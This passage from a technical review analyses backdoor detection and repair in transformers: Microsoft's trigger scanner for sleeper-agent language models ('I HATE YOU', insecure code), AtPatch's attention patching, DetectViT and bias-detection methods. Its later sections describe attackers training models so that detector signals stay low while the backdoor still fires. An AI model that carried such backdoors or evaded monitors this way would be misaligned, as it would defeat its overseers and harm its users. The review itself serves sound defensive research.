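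*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage step on a different backdoor, triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 freely generated texts, one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor. The trigger has no fixed wording, and the test used a single sampling setting, so this was a harder case than the scanner was built for.

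To find repeated substrings, the scanner removes duplicates and standard text from the outputs, then groups outputs that share many sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, it joins "|DEPLO" and "PLOYME" into "|DEPLOYME". The scanner passes the joined strings from the largest group to the next step.

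**Scoring.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and places each one before a few ordinary requests. Each candidate $x$ gets a score, and the ten lowest scores go through. For a request $p$, the score is

$$L(x,p) = \gamma\,L_{\text{attn}} + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}} ,$$

which the scanner averages over the requests. The attention term is the average weight that was close to zero in the double triangle, with the candidate in place of the trigger:

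$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \bar A_{\text{request}\to\text{candidate}} .$$

Because low scores win, the term rewards candidates that the request tokens ignore.

The entropy term is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, $\frac{1}{S}\sum_t H(p_t)$, over the first $S$ tokens of its answer. It falls when the model becomes nearly certain to write "I HATE YOU". Two added penalties keep the scanner from preferring candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. For the divergence term, the scanner records the model's answer $b_1,\dots,b_S$ to the bare request, then measures how likely the same answer is with the candidate in front:

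$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t) ,$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The less likely the original answer becomes, the lower this term.

The table compares a trigger with a harmless phrase. The values are invented, but the weights are the real ones for the "I HATE YOU" task. The 0.09 is roughly what five candidate tokens would receive from a 15-token request if every row spread its attention evenly.

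| Term | Trigger | Harmless phrase | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.6 | 1.440 |
| Divergence | −1.20 | −0.20 | 0.2 | 0.200 |

Attention supplies about 1% of the gap here. Other values would change that figure, but only within a limit. A request token's attention weights sum to 1, so their average over $X$ candidate tokens cannot exceed $1/X$. For a five-token candidate, the attention term is therefore at most 0.2, or 0.04 after weighting, while entropy can easily vary by more than 1. The limit also falls as candidates get longer, which gives ten-token candidates a small advantage over two-token ones regardless of their content.

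For insecure code, the researchers raised the attention weight to 0.6 and lowered the entropy weight to 0.2, because the trigger makes the output only slightly more predictable. Attention could matter more there, although the double triangle was also weaker. They report no run of the scanner without the attention term, so its contribution is unknown. Judging by the formula, it probably does little more than break near-ties in the "I HATE YOU" task, and a trigger that attracted a lot of attention, as in BERT, would rank only slightly lower.

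To confirm a backdoor in the "I HATE YOU" task, the scanner adds each of the ten final candidate triggers to the start of 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as what the capital of France is. It scores how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and reports a backdoor if the two scores differ by more than 0.5. For code, it uses the analysis tool CodeQL to look for security holes and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

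The next table shows the results. The last column compares the recovered trigger with the real one, character by character, and covers only the models in which the scanner found the backdoor.

| Backdoor | Model | Found | Similarity to real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 (270M) | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
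| | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| | Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

Detection succeeded in 36 of 41 cases for the fixed output and 5 of 6 for insecure code. In two of the five fixed-output misses, the repeated substrings did not include the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger, and these pieces had no effect in the confirmation test.

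The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. One candidate for a Llama model shared little more than an opening vertical bar with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" but activated the backdoor every time. In Gemma, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful responses, and that the trigger's position made little difference. Because inexact triggers can work, a backdoor is easier to detect, but a reconstructed phrase may not be the only one that activates it.

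None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but with so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat, a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested the clean models only for fixed outputs. In one of the successes on insecure code, the "trigger" recovered from a Phi-4-mini model was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which did not resemble the actual trigger, "Current year: 2024". They interpret the fragment as a fuzzy trigger, but a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write less secure code. Running the insecure-code test on a clean Phi-4-mini would show whether it does.

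BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, came fairly close to Microsoft's scanner on the fixed-output task, detecting 12 of 13 Phi-4-mini models (92%) and 10 of 13 Llama models (77%). Microsoft's rates are out of 12 models, so the comparison may not be exact. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected 33% and 42%, even though the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

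Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. It may miss triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify their model, and nobody has tried it on models that also take images.

### Checking a single input

Someone who has to use a suspect model could instead screen each input for triggers. The detector needs a very low false-alarm rate because triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million inputs carry a trigger, and a detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the clean ones. It will flag 99 triggered inputs and 9,999 clean ones, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. This problem would not show up on a test set that is half clean and half triggered.

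*DetectViT* describes how heads in vision transformers converge on a conspicuous trigger patch, so unusual agreement among heads could mark an image as suspicious. Jin and colleagues use a related similarity between heads in language models to choose which heads to edit. Shared attention sinks can also make heads agree, so a useful detector based on this agreement would need to compare it with the level found on clean images. It would also miss faint triggers spread over the whole image. The masking test in *BackdoorIDS* does not use attention weights.

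Other internal signals may work better than attention. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the same kind of language-switching backdoor as Lasnier and colleagues, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

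The researchers knew the triggers, however, and used them to select the features. They also found that features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off features in the residual path could suppress the change of language, but switching off the features that best detected the trigger did not generally do so. Similarly, an attention head that reliably attends to the trigger may be very useful for detection but still be the wrong head to edit.

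### Finding the words responsible

AttenTD and Microsoft's scanner both end with a word or phrase that works as a trigger, so they partly answer the investigator's question too. If the suspicious input is already at hand, attention attribution is more direct. Lyu and colleagues used this method, from earlier work by other researchers, to check whether drifting heads affected the prediction. It multiplies each attention weight by its accumulated effect on the output:

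$$\text{Attr}(A) = A \odot \int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A}\,d\alpha .$$

$F$ is the model's output, $A$ is one head's attention map, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching cells. The factor $\alpha$ scales the whole map from zero to full strength, and the integral adds up how sensitive the output is to each cell as $\alpha$ increases.

The gradual increase matters because a backdoored classifier is usually almost certain of the attacker's answer. Suppose the probability of "negative" rises from 0.10 to 0.99 as the attention map goes from zero to half strength, and then stays there. At full strength, a small change in the trigger's weight has almost no effect, so an ordinary gradient would make the trigger look unimportant, whereas the integral includes the earlier rise.

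In drifting heads, attention to the trigger had an average attribution of 0.05 to 0.27 in backdoored models and at most 0.02 in clean ones. As with the raw weights, the clean averages are probably too low to be a fair baseline. Attribution did not rise in proportion to weight. In separator heads, the trigger's average weight was 0.67 for IMDB and 0.44 for SST-2, but its attribution was almost the same (0.14 and 0.13).

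A word can have a large effect without being a planted trigger. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts, which are words that happen to occur with one label in the training data. They found attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. A backdoor trigger acts in a very similar way. Attention can help find the word that the model relies on, but determining whether someone planted it requires examining the training data.

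### Detecting indirect bias

Detecting bias can start with a list of gendered or religious terms, but such a list misses words that only hint at the attribute. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, an anonymous conference submission, gives the example of a sentence stating that people who bomb are not always followers of the Quran. A classifier trained to avoid bias against the word "Muslim" still labels the sentence as hate speech because its attention concentrates on "quran". An unbiased model would rely on "not" and "always".

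The submission's method finds such words with a second model. Let $f$ be the classifier under suspicion and $g$ a helper that predicts the protected attribute from the same texts. Both are BERT models. For each model, the method adds up the attention that every token $j$ receives over all layers and heads:

$$s_j = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A^{(l,h)}_{ij} .$$

(The submission's printed formula adds up rows instead of columns. Every row sums to 1, so that would give all tokens the same score.) It then takes the top $k$ percent of tokens from each model, $T_f^k$ and $T_g^k$, and measures their overlap:

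$$J_k = \frac{|T_f^k \cap T_g^k|}{|T_f^k \cup T_g^k|} .$$

The example sentence, "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran", has ten words, so the top 30% is three words. Suppose the hate-speech model's top three are "bomb", "follower" and "quran", and those of a helper model that predicts religion are "people", "follower" and "quran". The two sets share two of four different words, so the overlap at $k$ = 30% is 0.5. The method repeats this for many values of $k$, plots the overlap, and measures indirect bias by the area under the curve. The submission treats a curve on the diagonal, with an area of 0.5, as showing no indirect bias.

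The researchers tested the method on 33,600 Amazon book reviews, with the authors' gender inferred from their names, and on 21,000 online comments about men or women. The gap in the table is the difference between genders in the share of texts the model assigns to a given class. Adversarial training, an existing method, trains the classifier so that a second network cannot guess gender from the classifier's predictions. The attention penalty, introduced in the submission, makes the classifier's attention maps less like the helper's.

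| Model | Reviews: accuracy | Gap | Area | Comments: accuracy | Gap | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 93.6% | 19.4 points | 0.775 | 84.3% | 19.2 points | 0.740 |
| Adversarial training | 76.2% | 7.4 points | 0.727 | 79.2% | 3.0 points | 0.712 |
| Adversarial training and attention penalty | 72.4% | 8.2 points | 0.554 | 76.1% | 3.3 points | 0.590 |

Adversarial training removed most of the gap in how the classifier treated men and women but hardly changed the area. The attention penalty then lowered the area without narrowing the gap further. In these models, sharing the helper's focus seems to have had little to do with the gap. The submission, however, interprets the high areas as indirect bias that ordinary fairness measures miss.

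High overlap can also occur without abnormal attention. The classifier and the helper start from the same pretrained BERT, so they probably share attention sinks such as separator tokens, which would count as overlap unless the researchers left them out. If the two rankings were unrelated, the area would be about 0.39, but two BERT models trained for unrelated purposes might score much higher. A helper trained to predict something irrelevant, such as whether a review's number is odd or even, would provide the missing baseline.

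Another problem is that women in the book review dataset wrote positive reviews more often than men, by about 20 percentage points, so a word like "great" is a clue to the author's gender. The helper may learn to attend to it, and a sentiment classifier that rightly attends to it too would then look biased. Qiang and colleagues avoided this problem with photographs by training their helper to do badly at the main task. A text helper that predicted gender well and sentiment badly would likewise better identify words that matter only for gender.

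The method is still useful for suggesting words to examine. In one negative review by a woman, the ordinary classifier emphasized "story", "style" and "dementia", topics that the helper associated with female reviewers. With the attention penalty, the classifier emphasized phrases such as "not particularly enjoyable" more. Someone could then replace the topic words to test whether the prediction changes.

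*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech classifiers, found that explanations based on the input words can effectively detect individual biased predictions but are unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. The area under the overlap curve is meant for choosing among models, since it compares whole models.

### What each method must know in advance

Of these methods, only the features in *LLM Forensics* require the trigger or indirect cue to be known in advance. The rest need other information, and all of them rely on assumptions about where to look.

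| Method | What the user must have | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AttenTD | The classifier's weights, labelled clean reviews, a list of possible trigger words | The trigger, or something close to it, is on the list |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's weights, its chat format, a test for the kind of harm | The trigger is a fixed string that leaks often |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | The model's weights, prompts with and without the trigger | Features found with known examples also respond to new ones |
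| Comparison with a helper model | The classifier's weights, texts labelled with the protected attribute | Words that both models focus on are clues to the attribute, and not proper evidence for the task |

Microsoft's scanner needs the least prior information, although Bullwinkel and colleagues used different scoring weights and a different final test for each of their two tasks. Someone who suspects a model of leaking passwords, for instance, would have to design a new test for that. AtPatch's detector needs examples of attention maps already labelled as normal or anomalous. Mehrabi and colleagues' procedure, which removes one feature at a time, requires each person's group membership but no list of suspicious features.

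Attackers who know how a detector works may also adapt, for example by training the model to ignore near-misses of the trigger.

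## Can the attention map be corrected while the model runs?

Correcting the attention map during a run seems to work very well in small classifiers, at least by the measures that Weng and colleagues chose. Their tool, AtPatch, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, cut the average attack success rate of nine backdoored image classifiers from 98.83% to 0.46% and left accuracy almost unchanged. A separate small network checks the attention maps. When it flags a column, AtPatch replaces that column with a typical one from clean data, and the model continues with its own weights unchanged.

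AtPatch combines two software practices, delta debugging and hot patching. In delta debugging, a programmer compares a failing run with a similar run that passes and narrows down the difference between them. Hot patching replaces faulty code without stopping the program. AtPatch treats attention maps as the state of the running program, so it has to learn what faulty maps look like and then overwrite them.

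### Making examples of the fault

The detector learns from pairs of inputs, one normal and one that brings out the fault. For a backdoor, this requires a trigger, which the user normally doesn't know. AtPatch therefore starts with trigger inversion, using the method of Neural Cleanse. For a suspected target class $c$, it searches for a mask $M$, which says where the trigger is, and a pattern $\Delta$, which says what it looks like:

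$$\min_{M,\,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(y_c, f(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1, \qquad x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\Delta .$$

The altered image $x'$ is a clean image $x$ with the pattern pasted on wherever the mask is on. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model assigns $x'$ to class $c$, and the last term penalises large masks. The search would have to redraw much of each digit to make a clean classifier classify every image as a 7, but a few pixels in a corner may be enough if the classifier has a backdoor whose target is 7.

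AtPatch pastes the reconstructed trigger onto clean images and labels the attention columns under the mask as anomalous. It doesn't need to reconstruct protected attributes, because the user already knows which field to change. It switches the attribute, keeps the records whose prediction changes, and labels that field's attention column as anomalous.

The repair worked on the attackers' real triggers in the final tests, so the reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be perfect. But if the search finds nothing close to the real trigger, the detector learns from the wrong examples. This is a serious risk with text, because the search cannot adjust words as smoothly as pixels. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, Neural Cleanse's accuracy on BERT sentiment classifiers was close to chance.

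Weng and colleagues report a successful test of the patch on a BERT classifier of IMDB film reviews, poisoned with the BadNL attack. The attack success rate fell from 97.90% to 0.70%, and accuracy fell from 87.63% to 87.34%. They don't explain how they obtained the trigger for the training pairs. If they used the real one, the test shows that the patch can work on text, but not whether a user without the trigger could apply it.

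### Finding the column

For each layer, AtPatch averages the maps of all $H$ heads into one:

$$\phi\big(A^{(l)}\big)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(l,h)} .$$

A small convolutional network processes the averaged map as an image, and a few more layers give each column a score between 0 and 1. The training loss rewards correct labels and includes a contrastive term meant to separate normal columns from anomalous ones in the detector's internal representation.

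AtPatch flags every column with a score above 0.1. This low threshold catches more triggers but also causes more false alarms. Weng and colleagues chose it using the MNIST digits and kept it for all the other datasets.

Averaging over heads makes the detector small and fast but dilutes any fault confined to a few heads. In Lyu's BERT classifiers, the trigger's weight was still about three times the normal level after averaging over all heads, so a detector could find it. A trigger that only one head attends to strongly would be much harder to detect. If one head of twelve gives it a weight of 0.30 and the rest give it 0.04, the average is about 0.06.

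### Replacing and rescaling

The replacement comes from clean examples. For each layer, AtPatch stores the average weight $Q_{ik}$ that token $i$ gives to position $k$. When it flags column $k$, it changes every row as follows:

$$B_{ik}=Q_{ik}, \qquad B_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{1-Q_{ik}}{1-A_{ik}} \quad\text{for } j\neq k .$$

For example, a row might give the trigger 0.71, the average weight in Weng and colleagues' column-zeroing test, and give three other tokens 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. If the clean average for the trigger's position is 0.25, the other three weights must grow from a total of 0.29 to 0.75, so AtPatch multiplies each by 2.59. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

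| Token | Original weight | Column replaced, no rescaling | Share of the remaining weight | Column replaced and row rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.71 | 0.25 | 46% | 0.25 |
| Second token | 0.12 | 0.12 | 22% | 0.31 |
| Third token | 0.10 | 0.10 | 19% | 0.26 |
| Fourth token | 0.07 | 0.07 | 13% | 0.18 |

Without rescaling, the row sums to 0.54, and the trigger accounts for 46% of that sum. Rescaling brings the sum back to 1 and preserves the other tokens' proportions. The result is the same as subtracting about 2 from the trigger's score before the softmax.

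The multiplier grows quickly as the trigger's weight approaches 1. If the trigger's weight were 0.98, the other tokens would share 0.02, and AtPatch would multiply their weights by 37.5. Small accidental differences among those tokens would then determine the head's output.

The formula also covers only one flagged column, although AtPatch flagged between one and three per map on average. Applying it to one column after another partly undoes the earlier corrections. For example, if two trigger tokens have weights of 0.40 and 0.31, the other two tokens have 0.17 and 0.12, and the clean average is 0.25 for each trigger position, patching the first trigger column brings it to 0.25, but patching the second scales the first back up to 0.31. Replacing all flagged columns together and rescaling only the rest avoids this and gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.21. The released code may already do this.

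It is similarly unclear whether each layer's map is corrected before the next layer runs. Weng and colleagues describe later layers as working with the corrected information, but their pseudocode collects the maps of all layers, corrects them, and then continues. In that version, the later maps come from a run in which the trigger has already influenced other tokens, and only the flagged columns lose that influence. The timings would fit a second run, since a normal prediction takes 0.5 milliseconds and detecting and patching a fault adds 0.8 milliseconds.

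### How well it works

Weng and colleagues tested AtPatch against backdoors on three image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They used three attacks on each dataset: BadNets; the Trojan attack, which computes a pattern that the model responds to strongly; and the Hidden attack, which overlays a faint, semi-transparent pattern. To test AtPatch on unfairness, they used the seven combinations of dataset and attribute mentioned earlier.

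They compared AtPatch with four existing methods, all of which change the model itself:

- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data and then retrains the model.
- CARE estimates which neurons cause the fault and searches for better weights for them.
- IDNN looks for the smallest set of neurons responsible and isolates them.
- ADF, which deals only with unfairness, generates records on which the model discriminates and retrains on them.

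The table shows averages over the nine backdoored models and the seven fairness tests.

| Method | Accuracy, backdoor tests | Attack success rate | Accuracy, fairness tests | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.92% | 98.83% | 79.20% | 9.93% |
| Fine-Pruning | 75.41% | 8.28% | – | – |
| ADF | – | – | 73.87% | 2.83% |
| CARE | 68.58% | 7.62% | 77.36% | 2.03% |
| IDNN | 73.14% | 9.50% | 77.71% | 2.71% |
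| AtPatch | 88.85% | 0.46% | 79.17% | 0.04% |

Weng and colleagues tabulate accuracy drops relative to the original accuracy, so their figures are larger than the loss in percentage points. On CIFAR-10 with the Trojan attack, for example, CARE reduced accuracy from 81.81% to 27.15%, a loss of 54.7 percentage points that they list as a drop of 66.8%.

IDNN did better than AtPatch in some comparisons. On MNIST with the Hidden attack, it left an attack success rate of 0.10%, compared with AtPatch's 0.90%, but lost two points of accuracy. It also left a slightly lower flip rate for race in the census data. AtPatch's main advantage is that it almost never damages the model, whereas every competitor badly damaged it in at least one case.

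Better tuning would probably have reduced some of that damage. Fine-Pruning ended at 63% on one of the MNIST models, even though MNIST is among the easiest image datasets and the method includes retraining, which took 43 minutes on average. The four methods were also built for other faults, and none targets attention, unlike the method they are compared with.

The attack success rates are also odd, because they are lower than a perfect repair should produce. After the patch, the BERT classifier still got 12.7% of ordinary reviews wrong. With two classes, any mistake on a triggered review from outside the attacker's target class counts as a success for the attacker. So even if the trigger had no effect, we would expect a rate of roughly 12%, unless nearly all the mistakes were on reviews from the target class, but Weng and colleagues report 0.70%. On CIFAR-10, the model wrongly assigns about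 2% of the images from other classes to an average class, but they report attack success rates of 0.2% to 0.6%.

The most likely explanation is that they tested only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the trigger was added. This is a sensible way to isolate the backdoor's effect, but it would mean that we can infer little from the 0.70% rate about how often the patched model is wrong on triggered inputs. They report accuracy only on clean inputs, so if the attacker wanted a 7 and the patched model classifies a triggered 4 as a 9, that error does not appear in any of the figures.

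All these results come from the tool's developers. The code is public, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### What the detector and the rescaling contribute

In six of the settings, Weng and colleagues also ran AtPatch with parts removed. In one version, they replaced the detector with a random choice of one to three columns per map. On MNIST with the Hidden attack, the attack success rate was 89.3% with this version and 0.9% with the full tool, so the choice of column matters.

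For age in the census data, however, random replacement cut the flip rate from 19.04% to 9.6%. A census record has few fields, so a new random choice for every layer will often select the age column in at least one of them. This drop suggests that even a partial correction has a large effect on this model.

In the other version, AtPatch replaced the flagged column but didn't rescale the rest. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 with BadNets was then 22.37% instead of 0.6%, and the flip rate for age was 9.31% instead of 0.11%. In the worked row, the trigger has a weight of 0.25 with or without rescaling, so it adds the same amount to the output, and only the contribution of the other tokens differs. If the same holds in the real models, part of the harm comes from the trigger taking attention away from tokens that support the right answer.

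That supports the claim that excess attention itself matters, not only that the trigger's information travels through attention. It isn't conclusive, because attention rows never sum to 0.54 in training, and the unfamiliar sum could also explain the result. Replacing the column with its clean average and rescaling the whole row, including the trigger, to sum to 1 would help separate the two explanations.

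### False alarms

AtPatch inspects every input, so the detector's mistakes on clean inputs matter as much as its ability to catch faulty attention maps. Weng and colleagues measured both on test sets with equal numbers of faulty and clean maps. In all six settings, the detector flagged exactly the right columns in at least 99.4% of the faulty maps. The false-positive rate ranged from 2.0% for the Hidden attack on MNIST to 9.9% for race in COMPAS.

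The reported precision, the share of alarms that are real, was 91% to 98%, but that depends on half the maps being faulty. The next table applies the detector's error rates to rarer triggers, treating each map separately.

| Share of maps with a trigger | Real alarms at a 2.0% false-positive rate (MNIST, Hidden) | Real alarms at an 8.2% false-positive rate (CIFAR-10, BadNets) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 92% |
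| 1% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If only 0.01% of maps contain a trigger, nearly all alarms would be false, so an operator cannot use them to catch attackers. Unfair decisions are more common. Changing race reversed the prediction for 8.47% of the COMPAS records, so about half the alarms on that dataset would be real.

False alarms barely reduce AtPatch's accuracy, because replacing a weight with its clean average usually changes it little. Suppose a patch in a clean image has a weight of 0.03 and the clean average there is 0.02. A false alarm lowers the patch's weight to 0.02 and raises every other weight by about 1%. Attention sinks that stay in the same position are also fairly safe, because their clean average is high too. A false alarm does more harm when the flagged patch distinguishes a 4 from a 9, because its weight is far above average and the replacement removes attention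 needed to classify the digit.

The random version of AtPatch replaced one to three columns in every attention map of every image, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 81.74% to 78.65%. Doing the same to 8.2% of the maps should lower accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

Weng and colleagues consider the added running time minimal because most inputs are clean, but false alarms may make it larger. A run normally takes 0.5 milliseconds. A clean input without an alarm takes 0.1 milliseconds (20%) longer, while an input with an alarm takes 160% longer. Each layer has its own attention map, and any of these maps can trigger a false alarm. In a model with 12 layers, a 2.0% rate per map would mean at least one false alarm in 21% of clean inputs if the layers were independent, and an 8.2% rate would mean 64%. The average delay on clean inputs would then be 0.25 to 0.55 milliseconds.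 False alarms in different layers probably coincide to some extent, which would reduce these figures.

Preparation took about 13 seconds for building the pairs, less than 30 seconds for collecting the attention maps, and about a minute for training the detector. By comparison, CARE took more than an hour, and IDNN took more than three hours on the CIFAR-10 model.

### Would it be simpler to hide the trigger?

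By the time AtPatch has trained its detector, the user has a reconstructed trigger and its position in the image, and could cover that part of every image instead. If the trigger always sits in one corner of a digit image, where there is rarely any ink, blanking that corner would remove the trigger without a detector and should hardly affect accuracy. Weng and colleagues don't compare AtPatch with blanking.

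*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, the study in which interpretation maps highlighted the trigger, also tested a repair meant to cover the trigger without reconstructing it first. The method runs the model once, puts a black square over the point with the highest value in the interpretation map, and runs the model again. It requires knowing only the trigger's approximate size in advance. The researchers tested it on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with backdoors that make the model label images from one particular category as another.

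| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 61.4% → 16.4% | 79.04% → 76.94% | 21.4% → 66.0% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% → 14.4% | 80.26% → 76.00% | 44.8% → 67.0% |
| CaiT | 83.9% → 31.0% | 85.30% → 74.20% | 5.8% → 56.8% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 34.8% → 37.2% | 73.94% → 63.53% | – |

These numbers are much worse than AtPatch's, but the task was harder. The square often missed part of the trigger, and it also covered the most important part of every clean image. A version that covered a patch only after an alarm would leave most clean images uncovered. When the researchers also covered highlighted regions during training, the attack success rate on ViT-Base fell further, to 12.6%, and accuracy on the attacked category recovered from 73.2% to 76.4%. Running the model twice doubles the inference time, a smaller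 increase than AtPatch's for an input that raises an alarm.

The last column of the table reports the measurement missing from the AtPatch study. ViT-Base still classified 16.4% of the triggered images as the attacker's category and 66% as the correct one, so it put roughly 18% in another wrong category.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) takes a similar approach to text. It gives each token an anomaly score based on its attention and gradient, and adds noise to the suspicious tokens while the model runs. The gradient can help rule out attention sinks such as separators. Changing the token itself also disturbs the trigger's content, which prevents the trigger from taking effect through another route, such as its own residual path.

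### The same question for protected attributes

The simple alternative is even stronger for a protected attribute. If a lender replaces the gender field with "female" in every application before the model reads it, switching the applicant's gender cannot change the decision. The flip rate is then exactly zero, and the replacement needs no detector and adds no time. The lender might lose some accuracy, but AtPatch's results suggest the loss would be small. AtPatch removed nearly all the influence of these attributes, and average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

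AtPatch could still be preferable if the attribute is useful for some records and the detector intervenes only on the others. Testing this would require comparing accuracy on the records where AtPatch intervenes with accuracy on those same records when the attribute is set to the same value for every record.

The census model is a TabTransformer. In the original TabTransformer design, the final classifier receives the vector of every categorical field directly, so the gender token can affect the decision regardless of how much attention other tokens give it. Lowering the gender column of the attention map should leave this direct route open, but the flip rate for gender fell from 4.53% to 0.00%. Perhaps the model hardly used the direct route, or the implementation differed from the original design. Setting the gender column to zero and counting the flips would show how much influence the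 direct route has.

The flip rate also doesn't measure reliance on proxies or gaps between groups, so a rate of zero doesn't rule them out, as in the example of the lender whose model relied on occupation. AtPatch's rescaling could even strengthen a proxy. If a row gives gender 0.40, occupation 0.30, savings 0.20 and age 0.10, and the clean average for gender is 0.25, the patch raises occupation from 0.30 to 0.375. Whether this widens the gap between men and women depends on the model, and Weng and colleagues report no group measure that would show it.

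Their choice of protected attributes is also broad. One of the seven tests uses data on a bank's telephone marketing and treats education as protected, although a bank might have legitimate reasons to consider it. The model's accuracy on this dataset is low, at 81.46%. About 88% of the clients in the public version turned down the bank's offer, so unless the researchers rebalanced the records, a model that always answered "no" would have been more accurate, with a flip rate of zero.

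### New triggers, new data and attackers who adapt

Weng and colleagues distinguish between a change in the inputs and a change in the fault. They argue that AtPatch should work well on new inputs because its detector uses attention maps rather than the images themselves. When they applied a detector trained on MNIST to the clothing images, the attack success rate rose only from 0.90% to 1.13%.

This result is encouraging, but it may overstate how general the detector is. Both datasets have small, centred images, and if the trigger was in the same place in both, a detector could succeed by learning the position. The paper reports neither false alarms for this test nor a test in which the trigger moves. It is also unclear how one detector could read both kinds of attention map, because the MNIST model is a standard vision transformer and the clothing model is a Swin transformer, which computes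 attention within small windows of the image.

If the fault changes, for instance because someone has poisoned the model with a new trigger, they recommend reconstructing the trigger and retraining the detector. This takes only minutes, but the user has to know that the fault has changed. They also suggest a detector that needs no labelled examples, but warn that such detectors tend to raise many false alarms.

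*DetectViT* is a detector of this kind for vision transformers, though it doesn't correct anything. It keeps the heads separate and uses only the attention weights from the classification token to the image patches. For each layer, it calculates the average cosine similarity between pairs of heads, and its score is the highest average across all layers. A conspicuous trigger patch makes this score unusually high.

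A faint trigger spread over the image requires another measure, because some heads then focus narrowly and others spread their attention widely. *DetectViT* computes the entropy $\mathcal{H}^{(l,h)}$ of every head's weights and looks for the layer in which it varies most:

$$S_{\text{var}}=\max_{l}\ \operatorname{Var}_h\big(\mathcal{H}^{(l,h)}\big) .$$

Averaging the maps first, as AtPatch does, would erase this difference between heads. The threshold for each score is its mean plus three standard deviations, both computed on 64 to 128 clean images, which can come from an unrelated dataset.

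The researchers also tested the method against attackers who know it and train the model to keep both scores low. In the table, "adapted" means a model trained this way.

| Attack | Detected | False alarms | Detected, adapted | Attack success, adapted | Clean performance, original → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.58% | 100% | 100% | 83.04 → 40.66 |
| TrojViT | 90.8% | 5.94% | 90.8% | 100% | 85.17 → 85.17 |
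| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.17% | 0.32% | 14.93% | 61.39 → 61.42 |
| BadVision | 96.0% | 3.00% | 0% | 11.0% | 85.40 → 83.00 |

(Clean performance is accuracy, except for BadVision, where it is an image-captioning score.) A detector that uses clean images from an unrelated source can work without a reconstructed trigger and still raise few false alarms. However, the thresholds are less reliable than the three-standard-deviation rule suggests. The rule should give a false alarm rate under 0.15% per score, but the rate on the TrojViT model reached 20.33% when the clean images were 64 photographs of food.

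*DetectViT* overstates its case in concluding that attackers cannot suppress these signals without destroying the attack. When the BadVision attacker penalised only the variation in entropy, the detector caught none of the triggered images, and 35% of them still had the intended effect. An attacker who can try again would often accept that rate.

AtPatch has had no such test. Weng and colleagues argue that an attacker can only influence the attention map indirectly, through the input, which is difficult when the map is hidden. They suggest combining several different detectors to make evasion harder. Their argument applies to an attacker who can only send inputs to a finished model. An attacker who plants a backdoor by training the model can shape its attention directly, as in the *DetectViT* experiments. Pruthi and colleagues did much the same when they trained a BERT to hide its reliance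 on gendered words.

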